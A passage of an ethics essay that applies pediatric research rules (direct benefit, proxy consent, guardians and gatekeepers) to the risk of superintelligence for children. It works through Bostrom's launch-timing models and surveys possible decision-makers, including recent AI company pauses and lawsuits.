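Public health ethics offers some ways to reduce the conflict. *Gain-of-Function Research* describes frameworks for measures such as quarantine, which restrict some people's liberty to protect others. These frameworks require evidence that a restriction will work, favor the least restrictive measure that achieves the goal, and call for compensating the people it restricts. Stopping a company from training a model is milder than locking someone up, but the same conditions are reasonable here. A government that wanted to protect children from systems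 that might escape control could still let the cancer patient benefit from AI tools that pose no such danger. It would also need some reason to think the restriction would reduce the risk. If developers in another country built the same system anyway, the children would be just as exposed, and the patient might have lost years of access to a cure.

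## Benefits and risks for the same children: the direct-benefit test applied to AI

Children might also benefit from the cure that a cancer patient would gamble on. Some children get cancer, and today's six-year-old may have a failing heart at seventy-six. If advanced AI could prevent most disease, the children it endangers would have longer to enjoy the results than almost anyone else alive.

This difference threatens the analogy with research more than any other. The strict limit on parental permission applies to studies that can't help the child. A mother may not enroll her healthy son in a study with a 2 percent risk of death for the sake of strangers, but she may enroll a son with leukemia in a trial with the same risk if the drug could save him. So anyone who claims that no proxy could authorize AI risk for a child has to show that AI development is more like the first study than the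 second, as premise 4 asserts.

The reasons for the limit are also much weaker when the child stands to gain. A trustee may make a risky investment for a child's benefit, though he may not gamble the child's money on his own causes. A doctor who gives a sick girl an experimental drug to make her better isn't merely using her for other people's ends. Even the child's own wishes can count for less, since the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) allows a study to go ahead without her assent if it offers an important benefit to her health that she can't get outside the research.

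Such a study must still meet the requirements of section 46.405 that the benefit to the child justify the risk and that the balance of benefit and risk be at least as good as that of the available alternatives.

### What counts as a direct benefit

A "prospect" of direct benefit does not require proof that a treatment works. Under FDA's draft guidance, ethics committees should consider whether there is enough evidence that the treatment could help, and whether the child will get a large enough dose for long enough. The evidence may come from adults with the same disease, from animals, or from a change in a biological marker linked to the disease.

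As in cluster trials, the committee judges each part separately. A child in the placebo group gets no direct benefit from saltwater injections, so the risk of those injections must stay within the strict limit, however promising the drug is.

If AI companies had to follow the same rule, they could justify a dangerous new system only by benefits that depend on it, not by the benefits of existing systems. A program that reads X-rays may save a child's life, but it doesn't require anyone to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

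Even those benefits may not be direct. A leukemia drug acts on the child who takes it, whereas a superintelligence would have to discover a treatment, which people would then have to test, manufacture and get to her. Research usually helps people in a similar way, through the knowledge it produces. A girl in an asthma study may benefit years later from what the researchers learned, but this isn't a direct benefit of taking part.

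On a strict reading, then, AI development would fall under the low limit without anyone applying the two tests, but this seems too technical a way to settle a moral question. One good reason to ignore a study's later benefits is that they go mostly to other people. If superintelligence cured aging, however, the children who had lived through the risk would get the benefit themselves, and it would be far larger than any drug's.

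The lack of evidence is a more serious problem. No superintelligence has ever treated an adult or an animal, so an ethics committee would have only theoretical arguments that the treatment could work.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people alive today could gain enough from superintelligence to make even a very high risk worthwhile. Yampolskiy and others have compared building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient will probably die within months. He may die on the operating table, but if the surgery succeeds, he gains many years of better health. Bostrom considers humanity's position similar because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else is on course to die within decades.

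Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves future generations for later work and says his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Failure kills everyone immediately. Success stops aging, so that everyone's yearly chance of dying stays where it now is for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, at about 0.07 percent. At that rate, people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance of failure, launching increases life expectancy when

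(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The general rule is to accept the risk if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m1 is that chance after a successful launch. The model treats both as constant, so each is 1 divided by life expectancy. A life expectancy of 40 years gives an m0 of 1/40, and one of 1,400 years gives an m1 of 1/1,400. Quality of life is q0 before a successful launch and q1 after it. If life after a successful launch were twice as good as it is now, the threshold would rise to 98.6 percent.

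In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* at LessWrong, an online forum, Bostrom said he had picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even if the risk is high. He also warned that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading, because the simple model ignores many important factors.

### Does the benefit justify the risk to a child?

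Bostrom's average person is in their early thirties. A child has more years to lose, so the same extension of life justifies less risk. The table applies his rule to three people, assuming quality of life stays the same. The middle row is Bostrom's, and the other two are calculations from his formula.

| | Years left without superintelligence | Highest worthwhile risk if success adds 20 years | Highest worthwhile risk if success means living 1,400 years |
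|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 70 | 22% | 95% |
| Average person | 40 | 33% | 97% |
| Older adult | 8 | 71% | 99% |

If a successful launch would give people 1,400 years of life, age hardly matters, because everyone has so much to gain. But age matters a great deal if success adds only 20 years, since a launch with a 50 percent risk of death would then raise the older adult's life expectancy from 8 years to 14 and cut the child's from 70 to 45.

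Even a 22 percent threshold is probably too high for the child, because the rule treats a small chance of a very long life as equal to the certainty of an ordinary one. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. It would be seriously wrong for a parent to accept that bet on her daughter's behalf. Bostrom's later models account for this caution by counting each extra year slightly less than the one before. With the degree of caution he takes from health economics research, the child's threshold falls from 22 percent to about 17 percent.

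Readers on LessWrong challenged two other assumptions that make the thresholds high. The first is that death is the worst possible outcome. One commenter thought it more likely that a few powerful people would use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that meant 1,400 years of misery, as bad as ordinary life is good, the average person's threshold would fall from 97 percent to about 49 percent.

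The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. Another commenter suggested that perhaps only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would. In that case, the average gain in life expectancy across humanity would be less than five hours. The regulations also require a prospect of direct benefit for the individual subject, not just an average gain, so the girl in Nairobi would need a real chance of getting the treatment herself.

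So AI development could pass the first test, but only on optimistic assumptions. Someone can reasonably think that the benefit justifies the risk if they expect centuries of healthy life for nearly every child and put the chance of extinction at 2 percent, but not, at least on a child's behalf, if they expect 20 extra years and put that chance at 20 percent.

### What a delay would cost a child

Humanity could delay launching superintelligence while researchers worked to make it safer, just as the heart patient could postpone his operation until a better surgeon was available. The second test requires comparing an immediate launch with a delayed one, as well as with never launching.

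Bostrom's next model covers it. If the launch happens after t years, a person's expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − P(t)) / m1

The first part is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second part is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. P(t), the chance of catastrophe at launch, falls as safety research progresses.

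Bostrom uses this formula to find the best launch date for the average person. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent, the best delay is a little over nine years. Without safety progress, the average person does best with an immediate launch even when the risk is 95 percent, because waiting doesn't lower the risk and people die in the meantime.

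The formula also shows when a delay is worthwhile for a particular person, although Bostrom doesn't use it for children. Taking the derivative of E(t) and asking when it is positive gives a simple rule. Waiting a little longer adds to a person's expected life as long as

yearly fall in P > m0 × (1 − P) − m1

The term m0 × (1 − P) is the yearly chance that the person dies while waiting and misses a launch that would have succeeded. The term m1 accounts for the year of life the person has while waiting, which is worth 1/1,400 of what a successful launch would bring. The rule still works if a person's chance of dying changes with age, as long as m0 is the current chance.

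At a risk of 20 percent, the right-hand side for Bostrom's average person is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 0.019. That person should therefore wait if another year of safety research would cut the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points.

A child's m0 is much lower. In rich countries, roughly 1 in 10,000 children aged 5 to 14 dies each year (somewhat more in the United States), while m1 is about 7 in 10,000. The right-hand side is then 0.0001 × 0.8 − 0.0007, which is negative. Waiting therefore does not shorten such a child's expected life, even in a year when safety research makes no progress.

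| | Chance of dying within a year | Yearly fall in risk needed to make waiting worthwhile (risk now 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Child aged 5 to 14 in a rich country | about 1 in 10,000 | none |
| Bostrom's average person | 1 in 40 | 1.9 percentage points |
| Adult with 8 years left | 1 in 8 | 9.9 percentage points |

The result for the child arises partly because the model gives her a young adult's death rate after a successful launch, which is higher than her own. Correcting this makes little difference. Even if success ended death altogether (m1 = 0), the risk would have to fall by only 0.008 percentage points a year to make waiting worthwhile for her.

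If an AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, it will be down to about 4 percent by the time a healthy ten-year-old in a rich country is 25. It will still be falling by 0.4 percentage points a year, while his own chance of dying will be at most about 0.08 percent a year. He would still gain by waiting longer, so the best delay for him is more than 15 years, compared with eight months for the average person in the same circumstances.

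This calculation leaves out the possibility that life will be much better after the launch, and any preference for having good things sooner. Assuming that life becomes twice as good does not change the child's result, and neither does discounting the future by 3 percent a year. The two together do, because the child then loses something by getting the better life later. The risk would have to fall by about 0.9 percentage points a year to make waiting worthwhile for the child, compared with 2.9 for the average person. A guardian should certainly care about the quality of a child's life, but it is harder to see why she should care less about that life at forty than at ten.

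### The conflict between young and old

A 15-year delay may be good for the ten-year-old but would be terrible for many other people. Among people with a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, about 31 percent would die before the launch. Among those with a 1 in 8 chance, about 85 percent would. Bostrom recognizes this conflict and says that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

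In one version of Bostrom's model, the average person does best if developers build a superintelligent system quickly and then pause before launching it. Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. In one scenario, developers would normally need five years to build the system, and the risk starts at 20 percent. If they could build it immediately, the best plan would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years. By the model's rates of progress, the risk at launch would then be about 10 percent, compared with about 6 percent if they took the full five years and then paused for 1.3 years. The earlier launch benefits the average person enough to make up for the extra 4 percentage points of risk, but the healthy child faces the same extra risk and gains almost nothing.

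Bostrom also considers prioritarianism, the view held by many philosophers and economists that benefits to people who are worse off should count for more. He thinks this favors an earlier launch overall, because the worse off have less to lose and the old and sick may not live until a later one.

Whether the old or the young get more weight depends on who counts as worse off. The old get more weight if it is the people with the fewest years left, and the young do if it is the people who have lived the fewest years so far. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived for less time. A third view compares whole lifespans. It gives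 less weight to the interests of children in rich countries, because they can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress and so count as better off than most adults.

The view most favorable to children is what Bostrom calls the "full cup". On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little, as if a life were a cup that could hold only so much. The old then have little to lose or gain, while an early launch could deprive a child of most of her life. Bostrom agrees that the best launch date would be significantly later if this view were right.

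It would also make the first test much harder to pass. Suppose a ten-year-old can expect to live 57 of the 60 years before his seventieth birthday, and superintelligence would guarantee him all 60. If years after 70 don't count and his quality of life doesn't change, the highest risk worth taking is 1 − 57/60, or 5 percent.

Bostrom rejects the full-cup view because he thinks people undervalue late life for reasons that superintelligence would remove, such as illness, pain and loneliness. He adds that old people value their lives even now. In a survey of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The survey is good evidence that the later years are worth having, but someone can value an eighty-year-old's next decade very highly and still deny that the eighty-year-old may risk a child's first seventy years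 to get it.

Many old people would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents and might accept an earlier launch for them, so the two effects may roughly cancel out. But they don't cancel out when a guardian decides for a child. A four-year-old hasn't decided to risk her life for her grandmother, and a mother with heart disease who makes that decision for her has a conflict of interest.

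### Children who can't wait

Some children are sick or live in poor countries. Suppose a six-year-old has an incurable disease and a life expectancy of two years, so that m0 is 1/2. At a risk of 20 percent, waiting helps her only if the risk is falling by about 40 percentage points a year, which would eliminate it in six months. Even if success would add only 20 years to her life, the highest risk worth taking for her is 91 percent. If a cure would arrive in time, her parents have strong reason to want superintelligence as soon as possible. The rules allow riskier research with a direct benefit because of children like her.

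Children in countries with high child mortality also have more to lose from a delay. In the worst-affected countries, about one child in ten dies before the age of five. That averages roughly 2 percent a year, though the danger is much greater in the first months of life than at age four. If the risk from AI were 20 percent, waiting would be worthwhile for such a child if that risk fell by more than about 1.6 percentage points a year, which is close to the figure for Bostrom's average person.

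But these children have better alternatives. Most of them die from causes like malaria, pneumonia, diarrhea and complications of birth, which doctors already know how to prevent or treat. Bed nets, vaccines and antibiotics would save many of them without adding any risk of human extinction. Children who don't get the cheap medicines that already exist may not get new ones either.

The dying girl's case is harder, because no existing treatment can save her. In an ordinary trial, she could take an experimental drug while the healthy boy next door did not. An AI launch would expose them both. If he would do better by waiting 15 years, launching now makes him bear an extra risk for her sake, the kind of risk that the strict limit on parental permission is meant to restrict. But she could die if the launch is delayed to protect him. The research rules offer no way to weigh the two children against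 each other, because they were written for studies that can enroll one without the other.

### Objections to counting years of life

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations and looks almost entirely at people's well-being, with little regard for what they want. He thinks that if ordinary people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would find even 1 percent outrageous. He also criticizes Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

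He also accuses Bostrom of leaving readers thinking that a fast launch is a good idea while preparing an easy answer to anyone who objects, namely that he was only working out what follows from one moral view.

Bostrom gave roughly that answer when Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint on LessWrong. He said he doesn't endorse the view as the whole truth but thinks it may be part of a more complex one. Kulveit had also complained that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's preferences. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that someone can still analyze the options to inform it.

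This is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's point about consent. A heart surgeon who calculates that an operation would add years to a boy's life still has to ask his parents. The model can at most show that a proxy would have a good reason to agree, not that anyone has agreed. A majority vote of the world's adults wouldn't provide consent on children's behalf either.

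Another reader, worried about the missing future generations, reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect them. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years, and people can still expect to live for about 1,000 years. The healthy ten-year-old wouldn't have to sacrifice anything, since the best delay for him is even longer.

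The same reader noticed that Bostrom's simplest rule treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people. Few would think it right to kill nearly everyone so that the survivors could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from letting technology advance, even if the expected outcomes are the same. Any such reasons have to come from outside the model, so a favorable result for the average person doesn't show that anyone may impose the risk.

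### Is a safer delay available?

A treatment has to be at least as good as the *available* alternatives. If nobody has invented a safer drug, a mother isn't wrong to enroll her son in a risky cancer trial just because such a drug would be better. Similarly, a delay that would be good for children counts against launching now only if people can bring it about.

Bostrom doubts that they can do it well. He lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programs. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, so progress afterward would be sudden and more dangerous. A pause that came too early could make people unwilling to accept another when it mattered. A temporary ban could become permanent, and then today's children would grow old and die without getting the benefits.

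These dangers matter even for a child who loses nothing by waiting. At a risk of 20 percent, the healthy child is better off waiting if the risk stays level, but not if a bad pause makes it rise by more than about 0.06 percentage points a year. However, Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these dangers are, and several come from pausing badly rather than from pausing at all.

He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself when competitors catch up. But he thinks any such lead is only a few months long. Governments could impose a longer pause, alone or by treaty, but that could go wrong in more ways.

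Superintelligence may also not be the only way to a longer life. Several readers complained that Bostrom's main calculations leave out ordinary medical progress, perhaps helped by safer and more limited AI. He does model a sharp drop in death rates before superintelligence is launched, and finds that it makes longer pauses worthwhile. He also told readers that if people could become safe both individually and as a civilization, the interests of those alive today would favor a much slower pace. Ordinary medical progress is far more useful to a child than to an eighty-year-old, because researchers have about sixty years to find treatments before the child needs most of them.

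Whether delay is possible also depends on who is deciding. A company that stops alone may only let a competitor develop the technology first, so it can say that it has no safer option. The governments of the countries where the leading developers work have much more control, especially if they act together. And the companies can't all use this excuse at once, just as a surgeon can't justify operating too early by pointing to another surgeon who is doing the same.

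If governments can arrange a delay that makes superintelligence safer, launching it now fails the second test for healthy children in rich countries, even if the benefits are as large as Bostrom hopes. Premise 4 then holds for these children, and no parent could authorize an immediate launch on their behalf. If no realistic delay would reduce the danger, the second test is much easier to pass. A guardian who also shared the optimistic assumptions about the benefits could then have good reason to accept the risk for the child's own sake, and premise 4 would be false.

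## No guardian decides: who could act as proxy

Nobody has asked any proxy to decide about AI risk on a child's behalf. In a pediatric trial, researchers explain the study to the parents and wait for their answer, though there are limits on what parents may permit. Even a guardian with good reason to accept the AI risk can't authorize it unless someone asks her to decide.

This is a serious complaint against AI developers, but it doesn't show that no proxy *could* authorize the risk. Suppose a surgeon operates on a boy without asking his mother, who is sitting in the waiting room. Even if she would have agreed, he didn't have her permission, and he has wronged them both. But she could have given valid permission if he had asked.

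Anyone who claims that no proxy could authorize AI risk has to find a fault in every candidate. A candidate may have no authority over the children concerned, lack the authority to accept a risk this large, or be unfit to decide, perhaps because it profits from one of the answers. Some of these faults could be fixed. Another judge could replace one who owns shares in an AI company, and a treaty could give one body authority over children in many countries. To support the claim, someone would have to find a fault that nobody can fix, such as a limit on what anyone may accept for a child.

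### The argument from the parent

One argument would rule out every candidate at once. Nobody has wider authority over a child's risks than the child's parents (premise 6), and even parents are not entitled to permit catastrophic AI risk, so nobody is.

Anderson's *Parental Consent for Pediatric Research* (2006) summarizes two good reasons, given by the pediatrician and bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross, for parents to have so much authority. Parents know their children intimately and care deeply about them, so other people can reasonably assume that their decisions serve the child. Ross also thinks parents have a right to raise children by their own values without state interference.

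Litton (2008), in *Non-Beneficial Pediatric Research and the Best Interests Standard*, reports that in the lawsuit over the Baltimore lead-paint study, Maryland's highest court denied parents any legal power to enroll a child in research that doesn't benefit the child. The judges quoted a Supreme Court justice's remark that "Parents may be free to become martyrs themselves" but may not make martyrs of their children. Most commentators think the ruling went too far, because some very low-risk research that doesn't benefit its subjects is important for children's health in general.

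The claim that nobody has wider authority than parents is easier to attack. The remark about martyrs comes from *Prince v. Massachusetts*, a 1944 case about a guardian convicted under state child labor laws after she gave her nine-year-old niece religious literature to hand out on the street. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions and affirmed that a state has more authority over children's activities than over similar activities by adults. States also require schoolchildren to have vaccinations that some parents oppose, and judges order blood transfusions for children whose parents refuse them on religious grounds. So premise 6 is false if it means that parents can decide everything a state can.

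But these powers don't extend to risks as large as the one from AI. The smallpox vaccine, one of the most dangerous that governments ever required, killed roughly one in a million people who received it for the first time. A 1 percent risk of death is 10,000 times larger, and the vaccine also protected the child who got it. Court-ordered treatment can be far riskier. A judge may order chemotherapy that could kill a girl, but only because her cancer is more likely to kill her. The state, like a parent, can accept that risk because the girl herself may benefit.

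Conscription imposes grave risks on people for the sake of others. A government can send a 20-year-old man to the front, a power his mother doesn't have. But a United Nations treaty adopted in 2000 bars countries that have joined it from conscripting anyone under 18. War also endangers children at home, but people who defend a war don't usually claim to have consented on those children's behalf.

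All of this is consistent with a narrower premise, that nobody may accept a grave risk for a child unless the benefit to that child justifies it. With that premise the argument would hold, but the comparison with parents would matter less, because a rule that binds everyone doesn't depend on parents having the widest authority. The limit on parents would only be evidence for the rule. Someone who thinks a democratic government may accept grave risks for all its citizens, including the youngest, can accept the limit on parents and still reject the rule.

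The narrower premise also leaves open who should judge the benefit. A mother knows whether her son is afraid of needles, but this kind of knowledge doesn't help her judge whether a training method is safe. A public body with technical staff might be able to make an informed decision. If the benefits to children really did justify the risk, that body might then be able to authorize it. If they didn't, its expertise wouldn't give it the right to do so, just as skill at investing doesn't give a trustee the right to gamble with a child's money.

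Proxies can also share authority. Under the exception in section 46.407, the Secretary of HHS can approve a study that exceeds the ordinary limits, but researchers must still seek the parents' permission. Normally neither the Secretary nor the parents can enroll the child alone. So even if no candidate has the authority to accept AI risk alone, two of them together might.

### When parents are missing or unfit

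Children without capable parents are easy to exploit. Litton recalls the Willowbrook study, in which researchers deliberately exposed children to hepatitis to study ways of preventing it. The children were wards living in a state facility, so the government that was supposed to look after them had made them accessible to the researchers.

If a committee waives an abusive parent's permission, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017) requires a substitute safeguard that suits the study's risks and benefits and the child's age, maturity and condition. The waiver doesn't change how much risk is allowed, because the committee may approve only research that meets every applicable section of the rules. According to Anderson, Ross would never waive permission for research that offers the child no prospect of direct benefit.

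The rules restrict riskier research without direct benefit even more when the child is a ward of the state. Under eCFR's *Wards*, a ward in such a study must have an advocate in addition to their guardian. The advocate must act in the child's best interests for as long as the child takes part, and can't have ties to the research, the investigators or the organization that serves as the child's guardian. One person may be the advocate for several children.

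The lack of a suitable parent therefore never raises the risk a child may be exposed to, and it puts some studies off-limits. If the same reasoning applies to AI, a developer can't excuse itself by pointing out that nobody could ask the parents of 2.4 billion children. The research rules would also require another safeguard in the parents' place, but no AI company has to provide one.

### Who might decide

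The table lists six candidates. None was set up to accept a risk of extinction on behalf of the world's children.

| Candidate | Source of authority | Answers to | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents acting together | Each parent's responsibility for his or her own child | Courts and child-protection agencies | May want AI's benefits for themselves |
| Legislatures | Constitutions and elections | Adult voters | Voters and donors who profit from AI, and rivalry with other countries |
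| Courts | Constitutions and statutes | Higher courts and, in some places, voters | Usually little |
| Ethics committees | Research regulations | Their institutions and regulators | The institution may gain from the research |
| Gatekeepers | A position in a group, such as head teacher or mayor | Employers or local voters | Interest in the results, or payment |
| AI developers | Ownership of their models | Owners, boards and regulators | Profit from going ahead |

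Parents acting together would need to be unanimous. Parents have authority only over their own children, so a billion who agreed still couldn't decide for the child of one who refused. The parents of a dying girl might be able to accept AI risk for her, but they couldn't do so without exposing other people's children. Parents would also struggle to understand the decision. Anderson describes a study in which about half the parents of children in leukemia trials didn't understand that their child's treatment had been assigned at random. Those parents had much more help than anyone could give every parent in the world.

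A legislature can at least bind people who disagree, and legislators do try to protect children from AI. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* reports that 90 percent of the US public want Congress to put protecting children from AI harms ahead of growth in the technology sector. The original version of a California bill, the LEAD for Kids Act, would have required safety audits of AI products. Legislators later weakened it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it could lead to a total ban on children's use of such products. The debate was about products that children use, so legislators did not have to decide whether to accept a risk of extinction on children's behalf.

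Congress might have the authority to make that decision for American children, but it has none over children in Kenya, whom an American AI system could kill just as easily. A body with authority over both would need the agreement of many governments. People could create one, so this fault in existing legislatures doesn't prove that no proxy is possible.

An ethics committee could refuse a project, as Yampolskiy proposed for AI research in 2013. But its approval is normally required in addition to the parents' permission. If it judged AI by the rules on research with children, it couldn't approve the risk unless the project passed the direct-benefit test or the Secretary made an exception.

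### Gatekeepers and the power to deliver a group

*Ethical issues in the design and conduct of cluster randomised controlled trials* (Edwards, Braunholtz and colleagues, 1999) uses the term "guardian" for someone who can decide for a whole group. The guardian is whoever has the power to "deliver" the group, or cluster, such as a head teacher or a hospital's chief executive. If a trial changes something the whole group shares, like its water supply, the guardian agrees to the change and to the trial as a single package.

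Edwards and colleagues attached conditions to this power. A guardian should volunteer the group only if the group can expect to do better in the trial than outside it, and should first sign a form setting out the guardian's duties. They also favored safeguards such as approval by an ethics committee, because guardians may want the scientific results or receive money. The safeguards should grow with the risk, from opinion polls and citizens' juries up to a referendum in extreme cases. Edwards and colleagues admitted that individuals lose their autonomy in such a trial, except for any say they have in choosing the guardian and any right to be consulted.

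Gallo, Weijer and colleagues (2012), in *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*, objected that being able to give researchers access to a group does not give a gatekeeper the authority to consent for its members. In ordinary research, the proxy is usually a relative who knows the person and wants what is best for her. But the members of a cluster are often competent adults who never authorized the gatekeeper to decide for them, and gatekeepers seldom know each member's wishes and interests. Gallo and colleagues concluded that a trial that needs individuals' consent should not go ahead on a gatekeeper's consent instead.

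Only part of this objection applies to young children. A gatekeeper who decides for a four-year-old doesn't override a competent person's choice, because the child can't yet make one. But the gatekeeper still doesn't know her well, and she usually has parents who do. In a Canadian trial of a school exercise program, principals agreed for their schools and teachers accepted the program on behalf of their pupils. Parents could refuse to let researchers evaluate their children, but they couldn't refuse the program. That may be tolerable for extra exercise, but it would be a poor model for accepting a risk of death.

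Gallo and colleagues do accept that gatekeepers can protect a group. A doctor or teacher may refuse to let researchers approach a patient or pupil whom a study might harm. Researchers can also consult a community about a trial's design, although they don't have to follow its advice. Some groups have a legitimate political authority, such as a mayor or tribal council. If a trial could substantially affect such a group's shared interests, researchers should get the authority's permission too, but they must still ask individuals for consent.

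Gallo and colleagues hold that a political authority's legitimacy depends on widespread satisfaction among the people its decisions significantly affect. This test is hard to apply to AI. Toddlers are neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with Congress, and most of the people whom Congress's decisions about AI could kill live in other countries and can't vote for its members. If another country's government claimed to speak for these people, their satisfaction with their own governments wouldn't support that claim.

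On the older view of Edwards and colleagues, a guardian who expected great benefits from AI could perhaps volunteer everyone. But their test is based on the welfare of the group as a whole, and the best launch date may differ for adults and children. A launch could pass because it helped the old, even if most children would do better by waiting.

### Who decided in November 2026

AI developers can expose the whole world to AI risk, and they do so without anyone's permission. On November 30, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in an essay that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay would last "at least six weeks", from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident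 had prompted the decision, which the company made to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that someone would have to steal to copy it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, independent evaluators working within the companies and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He rejects a general pause because he thinks AI can be built safely and has great benefits, and because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

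A guardian would want to know all of this before deciding. But in the essay she has no decision to make, because Amodei has already judged that development should continue. His company also earns money from continuing it. He acknowledges the general problem in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that commercial incentives can make AI's risks more acute.

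Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to the September essay, that the industry should not regulate itself. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators can stay independent while working in a company's offices. If they earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company. Supervisors do work inside banks, but Karpf notes that the government requires banks to accept them.

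The six-week delay is some evidence against Karpf's view, because Anthropic lost time to its competitors, and by Amodei's account the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a trustee who sometimes acts against his own interests still has a conflict of interest. Outsiders also can't easily check what Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have planned to spend those weeks on other work anyway, and another answered that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause.

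Other people are trying to take the decision away from the companies. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they want to block further development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the executives' statements as evidence, including Amodei's estimate of about a 25 percent chance of AI going "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

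ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer advocacy groups. No child is a plaintiff, and no court has appointed the groups to speak for children. The groups are suing under a California law on unfair business practices, which lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property themselves. If they win, the court will have protected children without anyone having represented them. The judge could instead find that this law doesn't stop the companies, but that wouldn't amount to accepting the risk on a child's behalf.

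Some customers don't want AI slowed down. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers a September antitrust suit that accuses the companies of coordinating to slow AI down, possibly harming paying subscribers. A subscriber can sue over getting a worse product for his money, but it's less clear how a six-year-old could sue over a small chance of dying before she grows up.

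### Giving children a representative

One proposal would give children more influence over legislatures by letting parents vote on their behalf. The demographer Paul Demeny suggested it in 1986, and the German parliament has debated versions of it but never adopted one. Children make up a little over a fifth of the US population, so their parents would gain about a fifth of all possible votes there. This could matter for AI if parents voted for their children's interests, although nothing would stop them from voting for their own.

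Even so, a parent's vote is not parental permission. A mother who votes against a dangerous AI project may be outvoted by people who have no parental authority over her daughter. And if parents may not accept a grave risk for their own children, they don't gain the authority to do so by voting. A majority vote might still help to justify the project in some other way.

Children's commissioners represent children more directly. Norway appointed the first national ombudsman for children in 1981, and many countries have since created similar offices. England's commissioner has a legal duty to promote and protect children's rights, and can demand information from public bodies and publish recommendations. But a government minister appoints her, and the government can reject her advice. She could tell ministers that an AI project was too dangerous for children, but she couldn't stop or authorize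 it.

Israel created a stronger office in 2001, a parliamentary commission for future generations. The commissioner could demand time to examine a bill and give an opinion, which in practice let him delay legislation. Parliament appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006. A representative who can obstruct powerful people needs protection from them, which this office lacked because parliament was free to let it lapse.

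Courts can appoint a guardian for a child in a lawsuit, and campaigners have tried to extend the idea to whole generations. In *Juliana v. United States*, which began in 2015, 21 young people aged 8 to 19 argued that the federal government had violated their constitutional rights by promoting fossil fuels. The plaintiffs named the climate scientist James Hansen as guardian for future generations, though no court had chosen him. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that climate change had harmed some of the young people, but ruled two to one that judges had no power to order the remedy the plaintiffs wanted. The majority told them to take their case to the political branches or to the voters. The court didn't decide whether Hansen could speak for people not yet born. The plaintiffs tried to revive the case, but it ended in March 2025 when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

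In 2024, young people won a climate case in the highest court of Montana, where the state constitution guarantees a clean and healthful environment. So a lawsuit can protect children if the law already gives them a suitable right and judges can enforce it. Children threatened by AI would need a similar right and a judge who could order a company to stop before the harm occurred.

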